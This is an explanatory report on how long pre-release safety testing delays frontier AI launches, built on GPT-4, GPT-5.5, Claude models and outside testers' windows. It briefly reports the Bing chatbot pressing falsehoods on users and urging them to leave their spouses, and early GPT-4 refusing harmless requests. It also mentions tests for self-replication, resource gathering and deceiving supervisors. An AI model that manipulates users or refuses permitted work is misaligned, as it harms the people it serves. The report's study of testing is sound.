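# How much pre-release safety testing delays frontier AI launches

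## What happens between training and release, and what counts as a delay

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, test each new model for danger before releasing it. They check, for instance, whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon, break into computer networks on its own, or deceive the people supervising it. A common claim is that careful developers lose races because this testing takes time. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) says that "checking takes time, and time is what the race does not allow", and that a company that paused while the others carried on could lose years of work and its place at the frontier.

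Developers have a lot to do before launch besides safety testing, and whether a week of testing delays the launch by a week depends on that other work.

### From a trained model to a product

Work on a model starts with pre-training, a long stage in which the model learns from very large amounts of data. Post-training then turns it into a usable assistant and includes much of its safety training. One common post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts.

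Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, as training goes on. Anthropic calls them "snapshots" in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.) Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so that testers can see what the model can do when it does not refuse. Because of all these versions, "the end of training" may mean the end of pre-training or the last adjustment before launch.

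Staff usually get the model before customers do. In the essay *Staged release*, "deployment" includes use inside the company, while "release" requires use outside it. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before opening an early version to wide internal use, which it did on 24 February 2026. About twelve strands of assessment ran in parallel that day, according to *Section 4a*, hugobowne's summary of the model's system card. They missed the most worrying behaviours, which emerged only as staff continued to use the model under monitoring. Internal use therefore serves as a further test, and it continues while other work proceeds. It is also risky, because tests timed for public launch don't catch a model that misbehaves during training or inside the company, as the testing nonprofit METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public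 deployment* (2025).

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, is the best general guide to how long in-house tests take. The quickest method takes days and compares the new model's scores on mostly automated tests with those of a model that the developer has already judged safe. A deeper method checks whether the model removes obstacles that now stop an attacker, such as a lack of laboratory skill. It takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive the model, and longer if the early results look bad. The most realistic method measures how much the model helps novices by having some work through a harmless imitation of an attack with the model and others without it. These trials are so expensive that the forum suggests running them periodically to gauge the general level of risk, rather than for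 every model. These are the industry's own figures from April 2025, and they indicate roughly how long such tests take, not how long any particular test took.

People and organisations that the developer does not employ, such as METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute, also examine many models before release. The days for which these outside testers have access make up the testing window. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that in one to three weeks testers can find obvious weaknesses with tools they already have, but usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, but many windows are much shorter. Charnock and colleagues favour longer windows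 but accept that they may delay releases.

When tests reveal a dangerous ability, the developer has to respond, for example by training the model further, adding classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers), or limiting who gets access. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, bars deployment of a model with "High" dangerous capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards during development, regardless of launch plans. In September 2026 OpenAI decided that an upcoming model needed additional safety measures before launch, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026). Such repair work can continue long after the last test.

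Meanwhile, other teams prepare the servers and the product. They need enough computing capacity for the expected customers, along with prices, documentation and an interface. A shortage of capacity can limit access even when there is no safety concern. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped new sign-ups for its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan in September 2026 because use of its Astra model had strained its computers.

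Finally, the company decides whether to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the result. At Anthropic, the specialists' findings go to an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides how the new model changes the company's risk assessment. Companies can also choose how widely to release a model. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists five kinds of deployment, from internal use to open release. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview to a small number of partners because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model that Anthropic launched in two forms in September 2026. Fable went on general release, open to any customer,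 with extra safeguards, and Mythos went to vetted users with some of those safeguards relaxed.

### What can run side by side

Little of this work has to happen in sequence. METR's (2025) comparison of developers' safety policies found that they schedule tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. Anthropic tested several snapshots of its September 2026 model during training, and took some of its biological-weapons scores from an earlier helpful-only version. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing risk-management work before the final training run starts, to reduce the burden. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who first install safeguards strong enough for any plausible test result, then continue detailed testing during a limited deployment. Staff can also set up servers before the virology test results are in.

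Some steps have to wait for others. Anthropic bases its final judgement partly on the release candidate, the version it intends to ship, which can't be tested until it exists. Repairs have to wait until a fault is found, and a repair that changes the model may require new tests. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a 20-day window that the testers' version no longer resembles the one customers get. Developers can reduce that risk by testing later, but this may hold up the launch.

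### Four quantities

Arguments about safety and speed tend to run together four different lengths of time.

The training-to-release interval is all the time between a stated end of training and release, whatever the developer spent it on. The research group Epoch AI puts the usual gap between the end of training and public announcement at weeks or months, in a study of how long AI chips stay in use for the largest training runs. Testing fills part of that gap, along with server work, marketing and, if the stated date is the end of pre-training, post-training. The interval also misses any safety work done before training ends. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to secure its research systems, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.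 Both pauses came before the end of training, so the interval doesn't include them.

The testing window is shorter and easier to document, but it measures how long testers had access to the model, not how long they spent testing it. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of published windows, miclchen cautions that access seven days before launch does not mean seven days of testing. A recruitment date does not give the length of a window either. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its release, but did not state how long each of them had the model.

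Developers also spend time fixing the problems that tests find, through further training, new classifiers and tighter access rules, and then testing those fixes. They seldom report this time separately. A team can schedule a test for three weeks, but repairs have no set limit because the team cannot predict how long an unknown fault will take to fix.

The added delay is the number of days by which safety work postpones a release. Only this delay affects who ships first, because a rival gains nothing from a test that doesn't change the launch date. Three days of testing delay a release by three days if everything else is ready, but three months of testing add no delay if the developer would have spent those months waiting for servers anyway.

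Nobody can directly observe the delay that safety work adds, because nobody sees when the company would have released the same model without it. The nearest substitute is a slip in the planned release date, but the plan probably already allowed some time for tests, and plans slip for many reasons. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask laboratories to publish both time to build and time to check. That would help, but time to check alone does not show how much of the checking ran alongside other work.

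### The arithmetic

Start counting on the day the release candidate is ready. Suppose that tests take S days, that fixes take F days once the tests are over, and that all other launch work takes W days. Without safety work the model comes out on day W. With safety work running alongside, it comes out when the slower of the two strands ends, on day W or day S + F, whichever is later. The added delay D is the difference:

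D = max(0, S + F − W)

If nothing overlaps, the model comes out on day W + S + F, and so D = S + F.

Let L be the developer's lead, the number of days by which it would have launched before the next company with an equally capable model if there had been no delay. The developer loses first place only if D is greater than L, and it then launches D − L days after the rival. L already accounts for the rival's own safety work, because it is measured to the rival's actual launch date. If testing slows both companies equally, the order stays the same.

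The figures below are invented. They describe a developer with a 10-day lead and 30 days of other launch work.

| Invented case | W | S | F | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests find nothing to fix | 30 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 10 days ahead |
| Tests lead to long fixes | 30 | 21 | 35 | 26 | 16 days behind |
| Same fixes, tests cut to a week | 30 | 7 | 35 | 12 | 2 days behind |
| Nothing to fix, but no overlap | 30 | 21 | 0 | 21 | 11 days behind |

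If testing finds nothing to fix, three weeks of it do not delay the launch, and cutting it to one week would gain the developer no time. The other launch work takes nine days longer than the testing, so the first nine days of fixes cause no delay either. After that, each further day of safety work delays the launch by a day. Shorter tests would then help, but in this example even a two-week cut would not keep the developer in first place, because the fixes alone take longer than the other launch work.

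In real launches, safety work and launch work overlap only partly. Suppose R days of the launch work cannot begin until the safety work is done, perhaps because staff need the final model to set up the servers. The formula becomes D = max(0, S + F − (W − R)). With R at 10 and nothing to fix, the 21 days of tests delay the launch by one day. The formula can also overstate the delay, because the safety work takes less than S + F days if engineers start on fixes as soon as the first results arrive.

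A pause during training needs separate treatment because less launch work can continue alongside it. A two-week pause like OpenAI's could add up to 14 days to the schedule, enough to use up the invented developer's lead before the release candidate exists. Safety work can also slow a company without a pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference (the running of models) it monitors, which leaves less for other research.

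### Where the evidence comes from

The time between a model's published training and release dates is an upper limit on how long safety work after training could have taken, but it includes everything else done in that interval. Records and insiders' accounts of testing windows give a closer estimate of S, though many developers disclose no window and the known ones may not be typical. Releases that companies held back, restricted or cancelled are the clearest evidence of F, although the stated reasons come from the companies themselves. Delays caused by governments, regulation or faulty products provide a comparison, but a single late launch can have several causes. Much of the evidence about the years before ChatGPT comes from the later recollections of people with a stake in the story. Rival companies' release dates show who came first, but not who would have come first without any testing.

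## Dates that developers have published for training and release

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, GPT-4 "finished training" in August 2022. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, between 195 and 225 days later, depending on the day in August when training ended. People often cite GPT-4 as a model that its developer held back for months for safety. On that interpretation, the model was finished in August and spent half a year waiting for safety tests. Another interpretation is that only pre-training had ended, and OpenAI needed much of the time to turn the model into something customers could use. Most of the evidence for both interpretations comes from OpenAI.

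### What OpenAI did between August and March

OpenAI says it began working on a safer launch of GPT-4 in early August, and it started recruiting outside testers that month. It eventually engaged more than 50 experts in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. They tried to make the model misbehave, OpenAI retrained it in response, and more rounds of testing followed. For example, OpenAI used the experts' feedback to collect extra training data so that GPT-4 would refuse to explain how to make dangerous chemicals.

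One of the outside groups was the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR later split off. It tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and gather money or computing power without human help, and found the model ineffective at this. The center tested several early versions but never had access to the one OpenAI released.

Much of the repair work was further training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rank highly. This made GPT-4 safer, but the model still misbehaved where the instructions to the human raters had been vague, and it refused some harmless requests. To fix this, OpenAI had a copy of GPT-4 grade answers against a written rubric that separated proper refusals from evasive ones and safe answers from forbidden content. It then trained the model further, rewarding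 it for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. At launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

OpenAI also worried that releasing GPT-4 would speed up a race between developers, lower safety standards and spread bad norms. It wrote that this was "one of the reasons" it spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before the release. The company asked forecasters with good track records how different launch plans would affect the race. They predicted that either waiting another six months or launching more quietly would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months and did not say why, beyond describing the launch as a balance between limiting risk, allowing good uses and learning from real use.

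If OpenAI held GPT-4 back only to avoid speeding up the AI race, the whole wait delayed the launch, because no other work required that time. But the company never said that it held back a finished model for this reason, or how long any such wait lasted.

### Six, seven or eight months

People cite three figures for how long this work took. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that it had spent "6 months iteratively aligning" the model. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) gave the figure as "more than 6 months" after training finished. The third figure, seven months, is a rounded count from August to mid-March.

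The eight-month figure comes from the system card included in the first version of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, dated 15 March 2023. The separate copy of the system card on OpenAI's website has "six months" instead of "eight months" in the sentence about racing. It also has a footnote explaining that some safety work, such as tests of earlier checkpoints, began sooner.

GPT-4 was still in training on 14 July 2022, eight months before its launch, so "eight months" is too long for the time between the end of training and the launch. "More than six months" is accurate. OpenAI may have included the tests of earlier checkpoints or counted August and March as whole months, but it doesn't explain the difference in either document.

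### Whether GPT-4 was ready in August 2022

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to saying that GPT-4 was finished and waiting for tests. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Sam Altman* episode, recorded six days after the launch, he said that "we finished last summer", that testers got the model immediately, and that testing "takes a while". OpenAI wrote in its April post that it had "waited over 6 months to deploy GPT-4" to understand it better.

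GPT-4 also had many of its most impressive abilities by August. It became famous for scoring in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, and OpenAI attributed such results mainly to pre-training. On the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tested, the model did as well on average before RLHF as after it.

A model that can pass exams may still be a poor product. OpenAI wrote that the pre-trained GPT-4 needed carefully worded prompts "to even know that it should answer the questions". Even expert testers struggled to use it, so OpenAI based its risk analysis on an early version trained to follow instructions. On a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the pre-trained model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it did much better than GPT-3.5 after RLHF.

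Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, told Kahn (2023) that the company had spent about six months after pre-training making GPT-4 "both safer and easier to use", partly with feedback from ChatGPT's users (*With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*).

The finished GPT-4 was trained on feedback from ChatGPT users, so it can't have existed before ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022. That was at least three months after GPT-4 had "finished training". The released version could handle longer texts than the versions the Alignment Research Center had tested, and in some cases was better at solving problems. OpenAI tested the launch version internally on 10 March, four days before release, after testing a series of similar versions.

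So GPT-4 was still unfinished in August. Safety work could still have added a large delay if it made post-training much longer. Some of that work was plainly for safety, such as training the model to refuse requests about dangerous chemicals. Other work is harder to classify, such as training it to invent fewer facts, which customers want whether or not they care about safety. Altman said on the podcast that RLHF was perhaps "not even mostly" a safety technique, because it also made the system more usable. He described the line between alignment and capability as "much fuzzier than people think".

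The strongest argument that safety testing delayed GPT-4 for a long time is that OpenAI had been willing to launch ChatGPT on GPT-3.5 in a rough state, with biases Altman later said he was not proud of. Perhaps the company could have released an equally rough GPT-4 on the same day. If so, its higher standard for GPT-4 delayed the release by up to 104 days, though OpenAI spent some of that time making the model more useful.

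OpenAI probably did not have enough servers for a large launch before March. Even in March it expected to be "severely capacity constrained", so it capped paying subscribers' use and put outside software developers on a waiting list. Still, the shortage would not have prevented a small launch.

### GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing

Some of the public used GPT-4 before OpenAI announced it. On launch day, OpenAI's partner Microsoft confirmed that the chatbot in its Bing search engine had been running on GPT-4. Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi wrote in a post quoted by GeekWire that anyone who had used the new Bing in the past five weeks had "already experienced an early version of this powerful model". Those five weeks began on 7 February 2023, between 160 and 190 days after training ended.

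Microsoft had a version of GPT-4 good enough to release to the public in early February, and must have received it some time before. This suggests that GPT-4 was usable before mid-March. If OpenAI had accepted the same quality in its own product and had enough servers, it could have launched at least five weeks sooner.

The chatbot's behavior counts against the idea that GPT-4 had been ready since August. It insisted that false information was correct and tried to persuade users to leave their spouses, according to Fortune (2023). It also argued with users, and Microsoft had to find ways to stop this. If GPT-4 was still this erratic about six months after pre-training, it needed the post-training that followed. However, Microsoft built and configured the Bing product, so some of the faults may have come from its choices. OpenAI may also have had a better version by then.

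Bing also complicates the case that OpenAI was cautious. Microsoft was already offering the public an early version of GPT-4 under the Bing name while OpenAI prepared its own launch, so the safety work in February and March did not delay access for Bing users.

The evidence makes an added delay of six months or more unlikely. A few weeks to about three months seems more plausible. Testing may have added no delay if post-training for usefulness and the shortage of servers would have held up release for just as long anyway.

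### Later models

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 allows a rough comparison with GPT-4. OpenAI released the model, code-named Spud, on 23 April 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026). A claim in circulation is that pre-training finished on 24 March, a month before the release.

The first half misreads a news report. On 24 March, The Information's *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* first reported a memo from Altman to OpenAI's staff. According to the summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*, pre-training was already complete and Altman expected a very strong model in "a few weeks". The summary doesn't say when pre-training ended, only that it had ended by 24 March, so the interval between the end of pre-training and release was at least 30 days.

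It was probably longer. Axios reported that some employees of the chip maker Nvidia had tried GPT-5.5 for several weeks before the launch. If "several" means at least three, they had a usable model by 2 April, nine days after the memo became public. Nine days would be very little time for post-training, so pre-training had probably ended some time before the memo.

The launch came roughly when Altman had said it would, so there is no sign that safety work delayed it, though a plan made in March may already have allowed time for tests. Paying subscribers could use GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT and in the programming tool Codex from 23 April, but companies that wanted to build it into their own software through OpenAI's programming interface (API) had to wait while OpenAI added more cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI was also short of computing capacity, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI would shut down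 its video app Sora to free some up for Spud and other priorities.

For two other models, the earliest known date marks a testing announcement or the start of internal use rather than the end of training. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it was testing o3, one of its "reasoning" models (Fortune, 2025), and released it in April 2025. For Claude Mythos Preview, the earliest known date is when wide use began inside Anthropic.

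| Model | Earlier date and what it marks | Release | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, early version in Bing | August 2022, end of pre-training | 7 February 2023, preview | 160 to 190 days | OpenAI, GeekWire |
| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of pre-training | 14 March 2023 | 195 to 225 days | OpenAI |
| o3 | December 2024, testing under way | April 2025 | About four months | Fortune for the earlier date |
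| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, wide internal use | April 2026, limited release | Five to nine weeks | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | By 24 March 2026, end of pre-training | 23 April 2026, paying subscribers | At least 30 days | The Decoder, Axios |

The table lists a few cases and is not a survey. It omits Google, Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, though they may have published dates too.

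Only GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 have intervals measured from the same point, the end of pre-training. The interval was almost certainly shorter for GPT-5.5, even though its figure is a minimum. To match even the low estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI would have had to finish pre-training GPT-5.5 by about 10 October 2025. A finish that early is hard to believe, because Altman told staff about the end of pre-training more than five months after that date, as a step towards a model due in weeks.

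The figures for o3 and Mythos Preview can't be added to this comparison, because testing and internal use can begin before training ends. The four months for o3 therefore don't show that OpenAI was slower in early 2025 than in 2026, and the five to nine weeks for Mythos Preview don't show that Anthropic was faster than OpenAI had been with GPT-4.

One cannot tell from a shorter interval how much of it went on safety work, or whether that work shrank too. OpenAI may have cut its tests, or it may have become faster at the same work. In 2022 it had to develop many of its methods as it went along, including automated tests for comparing checkpoints, and a team can reuse such tools on the next model. A developer that releases frequent updates also has less to check each time if each update is small.

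Short gaps between releases don't show that a company prepared each model quickly, because it can work on several at once. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, for example, while it was still working on GPT-4. Goldman (2026) noted in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* that GPT-5.5 came six weeks after GPT-5.4. OpenAI could keep up that pace while spending six months on each model if it started a new one every six weeks.

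### Why the end of training is hard to date

When OpenAI released GPT-4, it described training as two stages, pre-training followed by RLHF, and attributed the model's abilities mainly to pre-training. The end of pre-training was therefore a reasonable estimate of when the model had those abilities. That date is less informative for reasoning models such as o3, which acquire much of their skill at hard problems through reinforcement learning after pre-training. Some of the abilities that safety testers look for may not appear until well into that later stage.

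A developer can also build several models on one round of pre-training. Suppose it finishes pre-training in January and releases versions in March, June and September, which are two, five and eight months later. The third version looks like it had a long delay, but the developer may have spent the extra time making it more useful and released it the day it was ready.

Goldman says models increasingly evolve through "continuous, incremental updates". Training of this kind has no obvious end, and this was already true of GPT-4. At launch, OpenAI told software developers using GPT-4 that it would move them to newer versions automatically, though they could keep the 14 March version until 14 June. OpenAI was still improving the model's handling of long documents and had opened image input to only one partner.

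The date a model's training data ends is easier to find than the date its training ends, but it is no substitute. Most of GPT-4's data ended in September 2021, about 11 months before OpenAI finished pre-training and 18 months before release. Using the data cutoff as the end of training would more than double the interval between pre-training and release.

Added delay is measured from the day the release candidate is ready. For GPT-4, the closest published date is 10 March 2023, the day of the internal test, but the launch version may have existed for days or weeks by then.

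## How long testers are given, in published records and insiders' accounts

Testing windows are easier to date than the end of training, because developers and outside testers sometimes publish the dates access began and ended. Most windows published since September 2024 lasted between three working days and four weeks. Insiders at OpenAI have told reporters that testers used to get far more time. They usually point to GPT-4, which OpenAI released more than six months after pre-training it.

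### Documented windows

OpenAI (2025) gave the length of METR's access to GPT-4.5 in that model's system card. OpenAI also gave a figure for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, and METR published a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model. The entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from Charnock and colleagues. For the other models up to April 2026, the table relies on miclchen's compilation, which quotes system cards and testers' reports. Those entries are less certain because miclchen compiled them with Claude Opus 4.6 and only spot-checked the results.

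Besides METR and the UK AI Security Institute, the testers include the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour; and SecureBio, which tests models on biology and biosecurity.

| Model and release | Outside tester | Window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | miclchen |
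| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" in METR's account | OpenAI, miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute, Apollo | Under a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days | miclchen |
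| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US center | One week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US center | One week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |

Two later models have outside evaluations but no testing window to put in the table. METR (2026) listed what OpenAI gave it for GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on limited release in June 2026, including the final checkpoint, the model's unedited reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire, but gave no dates. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company spent "multiple weeks" on its own search for weaknesses and its work on safeguards, which combines testing with repairs. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026 and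 done in partnership with the developer, but does not give window lengths.

A two-week window can contain much less than two weeks of useful testing. METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another version on 7 November. It learned on 11 November that the second version was final, and the next day that a bug might have affected that version's results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It had about two days to collect new results before sending OpenAI a draft report on 14 November.

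Some testing periods run up to the launch. METR had its version of GPT-4.5 for the seven days before release. The UK institute got Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before launch, and miclchen quotes Anthropic as calling this "fairly short notice". Results this late leave a developer little time to fix anything without delaying the launch.

### Insiders' accounts of OpenAI

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 (reprinted in the Sun Journal) that OpenAI had squeezed the catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o into one week. The model was the first big test of the company's new Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter said some members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a party celebrating the model.

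An anonymous member of OpenAI's preparedness team, whom the company made available, confirmed that the team had a week for the tests but said that was enough to complete them. He had seen in April that time would be tight and had agreed a fallback plan with executives, including chief technology officer Mira Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for a few weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model was ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results.

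The representative conceded that this was "not the best way to do it". Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company had not cut corners, had held back some multimedia features for more safety work, and would allow more time in future.

The launch date determined how long the GPT-4o tests lasted. Because OpenAI had a fallback plan, even a bad result would probably have changed which version it launched rather than the date. The tests cost money and strained staff, but there is no sign that they delayed the launch.

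The second account is the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), published in April 2025, shortly before the release of o3. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they were given "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months. They also described less thorough tests and fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

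One person involved in testing o3 said that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important. Windows Central quotes the same person calling the hurry "reckless" and blaming it on demand for the model. JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) reports that testers discovered concerning capabilities in GPT-4 only after two months of testing.

The Financial Times also reported two complaints about method, which appear in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One was that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then kept developing the model, which a former technical employee called bad practice. The other was that OpenAI had reportedly run fine-tuning tests only on older, less capable models. In these tests, testers train a model further on a small, specialised dataset, on virology for example, to see how dangerous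 it could become if someone else did the same. The tests require specially prepared data and outside experts.

OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no common standard required fine-tuning tests and said it documented its methods openly.

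OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5 supports part of this reply. The company ran automated tests for severe risks throughout training, on early post-trained versions and again on the launched model. It reused difficult prompts that people had written while attacking earlier models, rather than asking people to invent new attacks. Such tests take much less time than a new campaign with human experts. But OpenAI acknowledged in the card that its severe-risk tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts or further training might reveal more.

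On 15 April 2025, days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI published a revised Preparedness Framework. Under a new clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, saw a race to the bottom. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but objected that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Other experts praised its clearer risk categories.

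The clause covers safeguards, not the length of tests, but it could still limit how far OpenAI falls behind by being cautious. If a less careful rival launches first, OpenAI can relax its requirements instead of finishing a long set of repairs. One company's low standard could therefore lower another's.

### How the accounts compare with the records

According to the records, OpenAI gave outside testers days rather than months. METR had o1-preview for six days and GPT-4.5 for seven, both before the Financial Times published its story. OpenAI confirmed in its system cards that METR had tested earlier checkpoints of GPT-4.5 and o3. OpenAI says outside testers also received the final launch candidates of o3, but METR's results came from earlier checkpoints.

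The published records and insiders' accounts match less closely for o3 itself. Windows Central's summary suggested that testers would have less than a week, while METR's work lasted at least 15 days. Both can be true if some testers started later than METR. OpenAI used several outside groups for o3, including Apollo, the cybersecurity company Pattern Labs, and the US and UK institutes, but the o3 system card gives a length only for METR's work.

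In TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest models*, METR said that it had tested o3 in "a relatively short time" and with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. A later correction, reproduced in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, clarified that METR had not meant it had less time for o3 than for o1.

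GPT-4o is the clearest case of an account and a record that describe different tests, so someone could cite it as a model that OpenAI tested for one week or for ten. Miclchen quotes OpenAI as saying that red-teamers, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, had access from early March to late June 2024. About two and a half months of that came before the launch on 13 May. OpenAI said more than 70 outside experts helped. The Washington Post's single week covers only the Preparedness Framework tests, which the team planned to start "the moment we have the model". The red-teamers had been working on unfinished snapshots since long before then.

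Comparing GPT-4's six months with the "days" of 2025 exaggerates how much outside testers' time has shrunk. The six months included retraining as well as testing, whereas a window of days is how long one tester could use one version of a model. Outside testers probably did have more time in 2022 than in 2025, since the discovery after two months suggests that at least one GPT-4 tester had access for that long, far longer than any METR window in the table.

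The records do not show a steady decline after that. METR's testing windows for OpenAI's models are the best series, because the tester and the developer stay the same. These windows lengthened for most of the year after September 2024, from 6 days for o1-preview to 7 for GPT-4.5, at least 15 for o3 and about three weeks for GPT-5. They then fell to two weeks or less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The two shortest windows were recent when the Financial Times published its story.

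The drop after GPT-5 may reflect the kind of model being tested. METR treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a small step beyond GPT-5 and mainly had to check whether it fitted the existing trend. METR usually measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, against 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR then projected a worst case of about 13 and a half hours by April 2026, which was below the level it considered dangerous.

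Anthropic's testing periods give more reason for concern. The UK institute had eight days to test Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6 about ten weeks later. The US center had one week for each model. It is too early to call this a trend, because there are only two models and only one of the two testers lost time.

### The 20-business-day standard

The figure of at least 20 business days comes from the European Union's code of practice of July 2025, which AI companies can sign to help show that they comply with EU law. AEF-1, a standard from the same year that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, says more narrowly that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for substantially new systems. Giving testers less time for a small update could still be consistent with AEF-1.

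Twenty business days is four working weeks. The 15 calendar days that OpenAI reported for o3 include at most 11 business days, and the eight days for Claude Opus 4.5 include six. Several of the testing windows, including those for o1-preview, GPT-4.5 and o3, predate the code, so they did not breach it.

GPT-5 is the only model that may have met the standard. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. There are 20 weekdays from 10 July to the day before release. However, METR shared preliminary results on 1 August, after 17 weekdays, and miclchen could not establish whether METR's access continued until the launch.

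Under the standard, Claude Opus 4.6 would have launched 25 calendar days later, assuming that outside testing is the last step, that the launch follows on the next working day, and that public holidays do not count. The UK institute had three working days with the model, which Anthropic launched on Thursday 5 February 2026. Another 17 working days would have extended the tests to Friday 27 February and moved the launch to Monday 2 March.

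SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, which is six working days. OpenAI launched the model on 23 April, two weeks after the tests ended. The standard's 20 working days would have run until 29 April, so a launch the next day would have been seven days later than the actual one. If OpenAI would otherwise have launched on 10 April, the day after the tests ended, the standard would have delayed the launch by 20 calendar days.

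Even the figure of seven days holds only if the tests could not have started earlier. To give the UK institute 20 working days without delaying the launch of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic would have had to provide a version by 8 January, 16 days before Apollo received its first version. Anthropic may not have had a version by then that was fit for testing and close enough to the final model.

For the models with the shortest windows, the standard would have delayed launch by up to about three and a half weeks if testing was the last step, and by less if it overlapped with other work. These figures exclude the time needed to fix problems, and longer testing may find more of them.

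### What testers cannot learn in a few days

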